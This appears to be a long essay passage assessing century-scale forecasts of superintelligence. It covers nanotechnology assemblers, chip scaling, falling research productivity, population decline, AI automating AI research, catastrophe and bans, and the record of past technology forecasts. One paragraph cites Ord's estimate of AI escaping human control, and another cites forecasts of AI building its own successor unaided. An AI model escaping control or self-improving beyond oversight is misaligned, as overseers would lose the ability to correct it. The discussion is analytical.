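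Drexler's programme has advanced the most in protein design, which he regarded as the starting point for nanotechnology. In 1986 biochemists couldn't predict how a long protein chain would fold. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts many structures to within about the width of an atom, and other programs design proteins that don't exist in nature. In 2025 Dina Listov and colleagues reported an enzyme, designed entirely by computer, that performs its reaction about 30 times a second.

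These are the speeds of some of the machines, compared with Drexler's target. The steps are of very different kinds, so only the large differences mean much:

| Machine | Steps per second |
|---|---|
| Drexler's assembler (proposed) | 1,000,000 or more |
| Designed enzyme, 2025 | about 30 |
| Ribosome in a bacterium | about 20 |
| Delft's atomic memory, 2016 | about 0.1 |
| Leigh's molecular machine, 2013 | about 0.00002 |

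The target isn't absurd, since carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in our blood, can process about a million molecules a second. But the enzyme performs one simple reaction on one kind of small molecule, whereas an assembler would have to perform many different reactions on command.

*Chips.* In 2006 the National Research Council calculated that if the narrowest features in mass production kept halving every five years, factories would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. Wires on the best chips were then 90 nanometres wide, so by 2026 they should have shrunk to between 5 and 6. They are actually around 11, which puts chipmakers about five years behind that schedule. (The "2" in TSMC's N2 process is a name and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

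The delay will probably grow. Density now doubles about every 11 years, so widths halve only about every 22 years. At that pace, they would reach the atomic scale in about 2140. As the committee pointed out, silicon transistors would stop working long before then, so somebody would have to invent a replacement first.

### The forecasts for assemblers

In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers and the changes they bring to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. In 2006 he expected full nanotechnology around 2025.

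Kurzweil's date has passed, and Drexler's latest date is ten years away. Rintamaki divides the work into five milestones: any mechanically guided chemistry, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. In 2024 he thought researchers had clearly reached only the first. They seem very unlikely to reach the other four by 2036 unless AI systems do much of the work.

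The slow progress is weaker evidence against assemblers than it looks, because few people have tried to build one. Rintamaki writes that US government funding went almost entirely to Smalley's version of nanotechnology and that nobody funded the roadmap Drexler produced in 2007. Large industries worked on cheap DNA sequencing and faster chips, while only a few laboratories have worked on mechanically guided chemistry. But funders may have stayed away because they thought it wouldn't work.

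### Which forecasts need assemblers?

Drexler's figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power depends on strong nanotechnology. His figure of 10^16 instructions per second per watt is about 7,000 times the efficiency of an H100. But Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary chips could still improve about 207-fold, so assemblers would add only a further factor of about 35, or about five doublings. Without assemblers, the improved chips could do the same amount of computing with 35 times as many power stations.

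Few forecasters would need assemblers. If the AI data centres that existed at the end of 2025 used chips at the limit of present technology, their 30 gigawatts would provide the raw computing power of nearly nine billion human brains. This figure uses Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power of one brain and leaves out cooling. A forecast based on learning systems needs assemblers only if superintelligence takes far more computing than the whole human population does.

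| Forecast | If assemblers never arrive |
|---|---|
| Learning systems on ordinary chips surpass people | Barely affected |
| Emulation from slices of a dead brain | Still possible, but living neurons stay hard to record |
| Emulation from molecular machines inside a living brain | Fails |
| Kurzweil's merger of people and AI through nanobots | Fails, unless another kind of brain implant is good enough |
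| Drexler's leap to the physical limits of technology soon after AI | Fails, or takes far longer |

The best-known century-scale arguments do not need rapid progress in nanotechnology. Neither Rees's nor Hanson's requires assemblers. Chalmers's is more vulnerable to slow progress because it relies on brain emulation, and molecular machines would be one way to measure what each neuron does. But his deadline of centuries leaves researchers plenty of time to find another way.

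Assemblers would improve manufacturing more than they would raise the limits of computing. A factory that could make a kilogram of hardware in three hours, and could make more factories, would remove the shortages of chips and equipment that now slow the growth of AI. This could bring superintelligence forward by years or even decades, which would matter to a forecast of 2045 but make little difference to a deadline of 2300.

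So far AI has helped nanotechnology more than assemblers have helped AI, since AI systems solved much of the protein-folding problem that was an obstacle for Drexler. If that continues, a forecast that lists strong nanotechnology as one of its conditions for superhuman AI would be wrong about which depends on the other.

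## Is innovation as a whole slowing, and could it stop?

Technology as a whole still improves at a fairly steady rate, but maintaining it takes far more researchers than it used to. Any forecast that assumes centuries of innovation therefore depends on a growing supply of research effort. The world's population will probably start to fall this century, so that growing supply may eventually have to come from machines.

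### What steady progress costs

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the rate of improvement into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Research productivity* is the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. Effort can be measured by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If it were, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving exponentially forever.

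"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, has fallen in almost every area it examines. Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That figure ranges from 8 to 26, depending on how much of each company's research counts as chip research. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn and soybean seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, yet yields rose no faster.

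For medicine, they compared the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials published. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, it was little more than one. This ratio had risen for a decade before it fell, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. The measure is crude, since people also live longer for reasons unrelated to trials.

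| Field | Period | Time for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 13 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 7 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 20 years |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 10 years |
| Listed US firms, by sales growth | three decades | 6 years |

Cotton is the one exception in their data. Productivity in cotton rose slightly if research on pests and weeds is counted along with research on seeds.

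Across the whole United States economy, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Research effort grew 23-fold over the same period, while the economic growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain slowed by a little less than half. Opening new fields, as people did when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors, could offset falling productivity within each field, but it hasn't been enough to keep overall productivity steady. Bloom and colleagues drew the same conclusion in the revised version of 2020. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same pace.

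Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions whether constant percentage growth is the right benchmark. This is a fair point, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A chip engineer today adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did, and counts as less productive only because the same percentage increase now requires many more transistors. The right benchmark for superintelligence depends on whether the remaining gap should be measured as a ratio or as an absolute amount, which nobody knows.

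Progress is also uneven in ways that averages hide. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted nearly all US patents into more than 1,700 technologies and estimated how fast each one improves. The rates ranged from about 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to more than 200% a year for some network software. Most of the fastest technologies were digital. They inferred the rates from the position of each technology's patents in the citation network, so each estimate is rough, and a single rate per technology can't show whether progress is slowing. But the rates vary so much that we could infer little about computing from a slowdown in the average.

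### Are new ideas less important than they were?

Some researchers think that the ideas themselves have changed. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk argued in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. By this they meant that new work less often displaces the work it builds on. Their index for a paper or patent is

(*f* − *b*) / (*f* + *b* + *r*)

where *f* is the number of later works that cite it without citing its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *r* is the number that cite only the references. If everybody cites the new work and forgets its predecessors, the score is 1. If every later work that cites either the new work or its predecessors cites both, the score is −1.

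The average disruption score fell from 1945 to 2010 across 45 million papers, and from 1976 to 2010 across 3.9 million patents. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, lists other studies with similar results. One found a decline in biomedicine over just ten years. Another analyzed the text of papers and found that work departing from established paradigms has become rarer.

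Average disruptiveness fell, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. That is less alarming than the headline finding, since machine intellects may need only a few breakthroughs. However, a constant number of breakthroughs from a rapidly growing research effort is what we would expect if research productivity were falling.

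*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to flaws in the data. If a database records no references for a work, *b* and *r* are both zero, and a single citation gives the work the maximum score of 1. Many of these works do have references, but the database lacks them. The patent data begin in 1976, so a patent that cites only older patents appears to cite nothing. The paper gives the example of a 1986 patent whose original document lists 16 references, all to foreign patents or to US patents from before 1976. Such cases become rarer over time, which would lower the average score even if inventors hadn't changed. The paper reports that most of the decline disappears once works with no recorded references are removed.

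Park, Leahey and Funk replied to their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They used the critics' data, index and exclusions, and still found a statistically significant decline. They also pointed to evidence from the wording of papers and patents, which missing references can't distort.

The artefact is real and probably exaggerated the original decline, but the text-based results make it unlikely that it explains the whole trend. The size of the actual decline is uncertain, partly because reference lists have grown longer. A paper with 50 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of its predecessors than a paper with ten, which lowers the paper's score however original it is. The research on productivity is better evidence for a long-range forecast because it uses measures such as transistor counts and crop yields instead of citations.

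### What happens when researchers stop multiplying

If ideas get harder to find, the number of people looking for them has to grow. Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured research productivity, turned this into a model of long-run growth. In the version that Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, used, technology *A* improves at the rate

g = α · *N*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *N* is the number of people, each of whom may have ideas, and α, λ and β are positive constants. The constant β measures how much harder ideas become as technology advances. On the economists' estimates, it is about 3 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for chips. Chips have improved so much that research productivity fell steeply anyway.

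For growth to stay constant, *N*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β. So if the population grows at a rate *n*, technology's growth rate settles at λ*n*/β. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, not on how large it is.

A constant population still makes progress without any upper limit, although ever more slowly. A shrinking one doesn't. If the population falls at a rate η, and technology starts out improving at a rate g₀, then technology can never exceed

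*A*₀ · (1 + βg₀/λη)^(1/β)

where *A*₀ is its present level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles away. With growth of 1% a year to begin with and a population that shrinks by 1% a year, incomes would level off at 60 to 90% above today's.

Applying the same formula to chips, with β at 0.2, λ at 1 and a starting rate of 35% a year, shows how much depends on the number of researchers:

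| Research effort on chips | Time for a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|
| Grows by 7% a year | 39 years |
| Stays constant | 212 years |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | Never; chips level off at about 33,000 times better |

These figures ignore the physical limits of silicon, so they are an illustration of the model, not a forecast for chips. But they connect the slowing growth calculated earlier to the amount of effort. In the model, growth slows even when effort stays constant, but it still reaches the target within 300 years. If effort shrinks, it never does.

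In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly by 2100. More than half of countries already have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration. Projections that far ahead are uncertain, and Thorstad still cited a plateau of around 11 billion.

The number of researchers could keep growing for decades after the population peaks, because only a small share of people do research. Many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, never had the chance to do it. But that share can't rise forever. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a calculation that 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources, such as more schooling, which is limited because people can't spend their whole lives at school. The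 Center for Global Development also expects living standards to grow more slowly as potential innovators become scarcer, but sees "no reason to panic" about a rich world whose technology still advances slowly.

Three centuries is about ten generations, which is long enough for the decline to reverse. Jones mentions that high-fertility groups may come to make up more of the population. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. He sets this possibility aside because he wants to show what a decline would do if it happened, but it is harder to ignore in a forecast that reaches to 2300.

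### Hanson's long pause

Hanson's extrapolation of past growth supported the case for superintelligence within centuries, but he is also one of the main people warning that innovation may stop first. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. On that assumption, a shrinking economy produces fewer innovations every year, and innovation "grinds to a halt".

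A reader pointed out that, strictly speaking, innovation would only slow down, since the people who remain would still have ideas. But if the economy keeps halving, all future innovation adds up to a finite amount, and waiting longer doesn't add much to it.

Hanson estimated the amount in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, and afterwards halves every *H* years. Everything it produces after the peak, for the rest of time, equals what a growing economy would have produced in

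*T* = *D* · log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

years. The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If women average 1.48 children, the population halves about every 60 years, and *T* is about 43 years. Hanson guessed that the decline would begin in thirty years, so he expected about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Other assumptions about fertility gave him between 58 and 92. After that he expected a pause, which would end only well after fertility recovered, "plausibly many centuries later".

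He put the population peak much earlier than the United Nations does. If the decline begins in the mid-2080s, the same formula gives roughly a century's worth of innovation from now. The economy could also keep growing after the peak, as long as output per person rises faster than the population falls.

The weakest assumption is that innovation depends on little besides the size of the economy. Another reader suggested that better institutions would let a much smaller world innovate faster than today's. Hanson answers that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, without much success. That makes pessimism reasonable for the next decade or two, but less so for the next three hundred years.

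Hanson allows one way for the economy to keep growing. People could develop human-level AI cheap enough to replace the missing workers before the decline goes too far. He thought this would be quite hard to do in time. But researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, decades before his pause would begin to take effect.

### Can machines supply the research effort?

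AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and the companies that build them have published several measures of how much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the main ones:

- Anthropic staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
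- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This says little about the value of the code, since a longer program isn't a better one.
- In a test of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The measure covers what OpenAI put in and not what it got out, and the starting share may have been tiny.

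All of these companies have products to sell, and no outsider has checked most of the figures.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI improves faster and faster without any extra people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They multiply three quantities to find the strength of this loop, and progress accelerates by itself only if the result is greater than 1:

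1. *Return to research.* This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
2. *Research effort gained per unit of capability.* They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the quantity they know least about.
3. *Capability gained from better algorithms.* A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency brings about 6.5 points.

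The loop passes the threshold if each point of capability adds at least 15% to research effort. To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 nobody could show that AI made engineers faster. If the gain since then is fourfold, each point has added about 9%, a little over half of what the loop needs, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

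They call the calculation very rough, and changing one input reverses the answer. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. If productivity doubles rather than quadruples, each point adds only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the loop is strong enough.

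Forecasters were divided too. In a METR exercise in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because even fully automated research won't accelerate progress if each improvement makes the next one hard enough to find.

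For a century-scale forecast to hold, machines only have to make up for missing researchers, which requires much less than an acceleration. Suppose research effort equals people^(1−*s*) × machines^*s*, where *s* is the weight of machines in the work. If the number of people falls by 1% a year and *s* is a half, machine input has to grow by only about 1% a year to keep total effort steady. Even if *s* is a tenth, growth of about 9% a year is enough. The world's stock of AI computing has lately grown 3.3-fold a year. That pace can't last, but growth could slow greatly and still meet the requirement.

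A more serious worry is that machines might be good at the wrong kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program run faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. It might therefore speed up work on algorithms without much helping the engineers who design power stations or repair chip factories, whom a shrinking population would leave in short supply. Their work would become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described.

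Research may also need large experiments that cleverness can't replace. Economists have used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to measure whether more researchers can make up for less computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. High-quality data could also run short, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger projects. Each of these would slow AI research, but none is a reason for it to stop. Even if research effort only stays constant, Jones's model allows progress without limit.

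### Disasters, bans and pauses

Obstacles other than a shortage of ideas, which Chalmers called defeaters, could also end the work. For a forecast that spans centuries, the length of any interruption matters most.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees himself gave present-day civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He counted severe setbacks as well as extinction, so this isn't a 50% chance that research ends permanently. A war or an engineered pandemic that destroyed the world's chip factories might delay superintelligence by fifty years and still leave time for it to arrive by 2300.

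In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, meaning human extinction or another irreversible loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. He thought the largest source of that risk was AI escaping human control, which he gave a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. A disaster of that kind would mostly happen because very powerful machines had arrived, so it would hardly refute a forecast that they were coming.

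Excluding AI, Ord's figures put the risk of catastrophe over the next century at roughly one in fifteen. If we assume the risk stays the same for three centuries, the chance that a catastrophe would end the work is about 19%. Ord's numbers are subjective judgements, and forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which a later section covers, mostly gave lower odds. Even on Ord's figures, the risk of catastrophe is a good reason not to be nearly certain that superintelligence will come, but it is too low to justify expecting that it never will.

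People could also decide to stop. AI companies paused training several times in 2026, but each pause was short or limited. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week halt to part of its training in August. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Altman agreed. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. Supporters of pacing mostly want AI to arrive more slowly and safely, and few propose that it never arrive.

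Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Such obstacles could matter a lot to a forecast for 2030 but less to one for 2300, because builders will have had plenty of time to go somewhere else.

A ban would make a century-scale forecast wrong only if it covered every country that could do the work and stayed in force. If a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of lapsing in any given year, its chance of surviving for 300 years is about 5%. If the yearly chance of lapsing is 0.1%, the chance of survival rises to 74%. Few political arrangements have been that durable, and enforcement would get harder as computers became cheaper. A stable world government might maintain such a ban, perhaps with help from AI systems short of superintelligence.

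A long delay could do as much damage as a permanent stop if Hanson is right about population. If governments banned advanced AI in 2030 and lifted the ban in 2090, the researchers who resumed the work would belong to a shrinking population, without the machines that could have replaced the missing people. Hanson made a milder version of this point, warning that deliberately slowing AI would make the deadline harder to meet. His argument holds only if the pause in innovation would last for centuries and the ban also kept people from using the simpler AI systems that already help with research.

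## How have earlier long-range technology forecasts fared?

Several researchers have checked large collections of old technology forecasts. Usually between a third and a half came true. Forecasts about computing did much better, but the best-known early forecasts of human-level AI all gave dates that were too early. Most of the forecasts they checked were for decades ahead, so the results are only indirect evidence about century-scale forecasts.

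### How many came true?

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?". About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning their average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The experts gave their best grades to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the spread of business computers, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

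Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, studied a broader set of forecasts, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. She took forecasts with lead times of at least ten years from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. A forecast that named a year succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 35% of all the forecasts checked and 37% of those about technology succeeded.

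Studies like these can mislead if the forecasters they score are remembered because they turned out to be right. To try to avoid this, Holden Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction rather than their accuracy, as he describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb ignored the fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the three writers were neither great nor terrible forecasters.

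| Forecasts | Number scored | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener (Albright) | 100 | 33 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| 16 reports (Mullins) | 435 | 10 to 36 | Within 30% of the lead time | 35% |
| Asimov (Karnofsky) | 66 | 30 or more | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |
| Clarke (Karnofsky) | 325 | 30 or more | Same | 47% |
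| Heinlein (Karnofsky) | 67 | 30 or more | Same | 32% |

Older forecasts were about as accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions he collected had come true or were coming true. Technical experts were only slightly more accurate than everyone else.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports a much higher figure, an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020. But this figure averages experts' ratings, which can give partial credit to a half-right forecast, so it isn't comparable with a share of forecasts that came true.

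### What does a hit rate of 40% mean?

The share of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts that came true is hard to judge without knowing how likely they thought each one was. If they had given each innovation a 45% chance, their result would be perfect. But they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, and they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given everything on the main list a better than 83% chance, which would make them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky concludes more mildly that futurists can be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true.

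Most forecasters never stated their confidence at all. This is one of seven reasons that Muehlhauser gave in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, for learning so little from old forecasts:

1. Many are too vague to judge.
2. For others, nobody kept the data needed to check them.
3. Forecasters seldom put numbers on their confidence.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody can tell how hard the questions were.
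5. Forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy.
6. The studies can't show which methods caused the successes.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts that people want to rely on today.

The first problem is severe for AI. A 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It isn't clear whether a program that scores well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would count as one.

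Mullins compared the seven forecasting methods in her sample with random guessing, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time under her rule. Trend extrapolation, computer models and scenarios did better than this, with success rates of 31% to 49% after she removed some outliers. Expert panels succeeded only 17% of the time. Mullins concluded that all seven methods were better than guessing, but her test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the results were bad enough to reject this. The expert panels' results weren't quite bad enough, which doesn't show that they were better than chance.

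Nearly all the expert forecasts in her sample came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low score may reflect the faults of that report more than those of experts in general. The score may therefore be only weak evidence against the expert surveys that supply most of today's predicted dates for human-level AI.

Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Clarke was right 58% of the time and Asimov 48%, about as often as on their easier predictions. Heinlein got 1 of 17 right. Unless the scorers were too generous, Clarke and Asimov could predict developments beyond the trends of their time.

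Scorers' results differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model grade predictions from one of Asimov's articles, and its grades matched Arb's in seven of ten cases. Dan Luu, who scored a different group of futurists, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%.

### Why computing did better

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list of forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communications had come true, while no other field did better than 50%. He attributed this success to steady trends in the underlying technology, since anyone who expected computers to keep getting cheaper could work out many of the consequences.

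Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found the same advantage for computers and for autonomous and robotic technologies, but their data did not explain it. The economist John Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who projected the then-recent pace of change forward would have expected far more change in materials, transport and drugs than happened, and too little only in electronics.

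This is mildly encouraging for a forecast of superintelligence, since computing is the one field that every route to a machine intellect requires. But the successful forecasts were mostly about new uses for cheaper and faster computers. Human-level AI also required software that nobody knew how to write, so accurate forecasts about business computers don't justify giving it an 80% chance.

The three writers' scores contain another useful pattern. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Leaving out ambiguous cases, the shares that came true were:

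| | What technology can do | How it affects the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |

Wise also found that people predicted new technologies better than their effects. As Kay pointed out, automated grocery shops were feasible by the 1990s, but shoppers didn't want them. A century-scale forecast of superintelligence is mainly about what machines will be able to do, which is the easier kind of prediction, but it still depends on people choosing to build the machines.

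### A survey that has partly come due

In 2005 William Bainbridge, who had co-edited the government report on converging technologies, published a survey of 26 contributors to that report and its successors. He asked them when 76 applications of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would be substantially achieved, and reported the median year for each. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* (2014) infers from one of the reports that the contributors were mostly experts from government, universities and companies, and that few worked in AI.

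Six of the applications are too broad to check, such as a great improvement in human health. Of the other 70, 37 had median years between 2010 and 2025, so they can now be scored. Here, an application counts as met only if everything it describes existed and was in routine use by the end of its median year. It counts as partly met if only some of it did, or if people used it only on a small scale. It counts as too vague if it describes only a vast improvement in something, with nothing to measure.

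| Field | Due | Met | Partly met | Not met | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communications | 11 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensors and new materials | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Biology and medicine | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cognition, education and society | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 37 | 7 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

These grades are judgements, and another scorer would change some of them. Of the 31 applications clear enough to grade, 23% were fully met. The score is 48% if partly met ones earn half a point and 74% if they earn a full point. The choice of scoring rule matters more here than any difference between this survey and the earlier studies.

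The most striking success was in computing. The contributors expected that by 2025 many people would carry a personalised artificial adviser that understood their emotions and helped them think through decisions. By then hundreds of millions of people had chatbots on their phones, and many asked them for personal advice. The forecast describes these chatbots well, although it is debatable whether they understand anyone's emotions.

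Other computing forecasts were right about the technology but overestimated how widely it would spread. One forecast was that people would have instant access to information anywhere in the world by 2015, but fewer than half the world's people were online that year. The only clearly wrong forecast was that disabled people would by then use the internet as quickly and easily as everyone else.

All three successes in defence depended heavily on computing: simulated battlefields for training, better-connected soldiers, and small, affordable sensors that report in real time. The forecasters were much too optimistic about chemical and biological sensors. They expected cheap devices to give error-free warning of attacks by 2020, and personal gadgets to reveal what was in people's food.

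In biology, laboratory tools for studying DNA and cells arrived on time, but human bodies that resist stress and ageing did not. The gap between sequencing and drug development is similar. Most of the cognitive forecasts that were clear enough to grade were about changes in teaching or institutions, and none was fully met. For example, schools were expected to routinely monitor pupils' brain activity by 2025 to assess their strengths, but they don't.

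Some forecasts were too cautious. The contributors expected sequencing everyone's genome to become technically and economically possible by 2035, but the fall in sequencing costs had arguably made it possible more than a decade early. The same forecast added that people would then fully understand how genes affect human performance, which is nowhere near true.

The latest date on the list was 2085, for the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Like the forecast about genomes, this one may have come true only in part. By Carlsmith's best guess, the computing power existed before 2020, but the knowledge is still missing.

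The contributors expected mass-produced molecular motors by 2040 and surgical nanorobots by 2050, decades before machines equivalent to a brain. That order now looks likely to be reversed, because nanotechnology has advanced slowly since then and AI researchers now expect high-level machine intelligence well before 2085. The two AI milestones aren't identical, though, since a machine could do every human task without working like a brain.

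### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts that set a date for human-level AI have a poor record. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could not. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century also failed to come true.

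Simon had already been too early about chess. In 1958 he and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, but not until 1997, almost three decades after their deadline.

Their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Nearly all the answers were divided between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. The twenty-year forecasts expired in 1992 and the fifty-year ones in 2022, when language models were impressive but still failed at many things an ordinary adult can do. Those who chose more than fifty years were therefore right to expect a long wait, but their answer set no upper limit on it.

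In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a larger collection of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third, though made at different times, put it 15 to 25 years ahead. This pattern probably reflects forecasters more than AI, since a date about twenty years away is soon enough to be exciting but far enough off that few people will remember to check.

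Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column.

This history is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert finds it plausible. It is only a weak reason to doubt that human-level AI will come within centuries, because failed twenty-year forecasts mostly count against other twenty-year forecasts. Under Davidson's rule, someone who first put the chance of success at 1 in 300 per year would lower that estimate only to 1 in 360 after sixty years of failure.

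### Do forecasts get worse with distance?

Mullins found almost no difference in accuracy between shorter and longer forecasts. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those for 11 to 20 years 33%, and longer ones 36%. But her rule allowed larger errors in longer forecasts, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as right, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. In earlier work on technology alone, her team had found that forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

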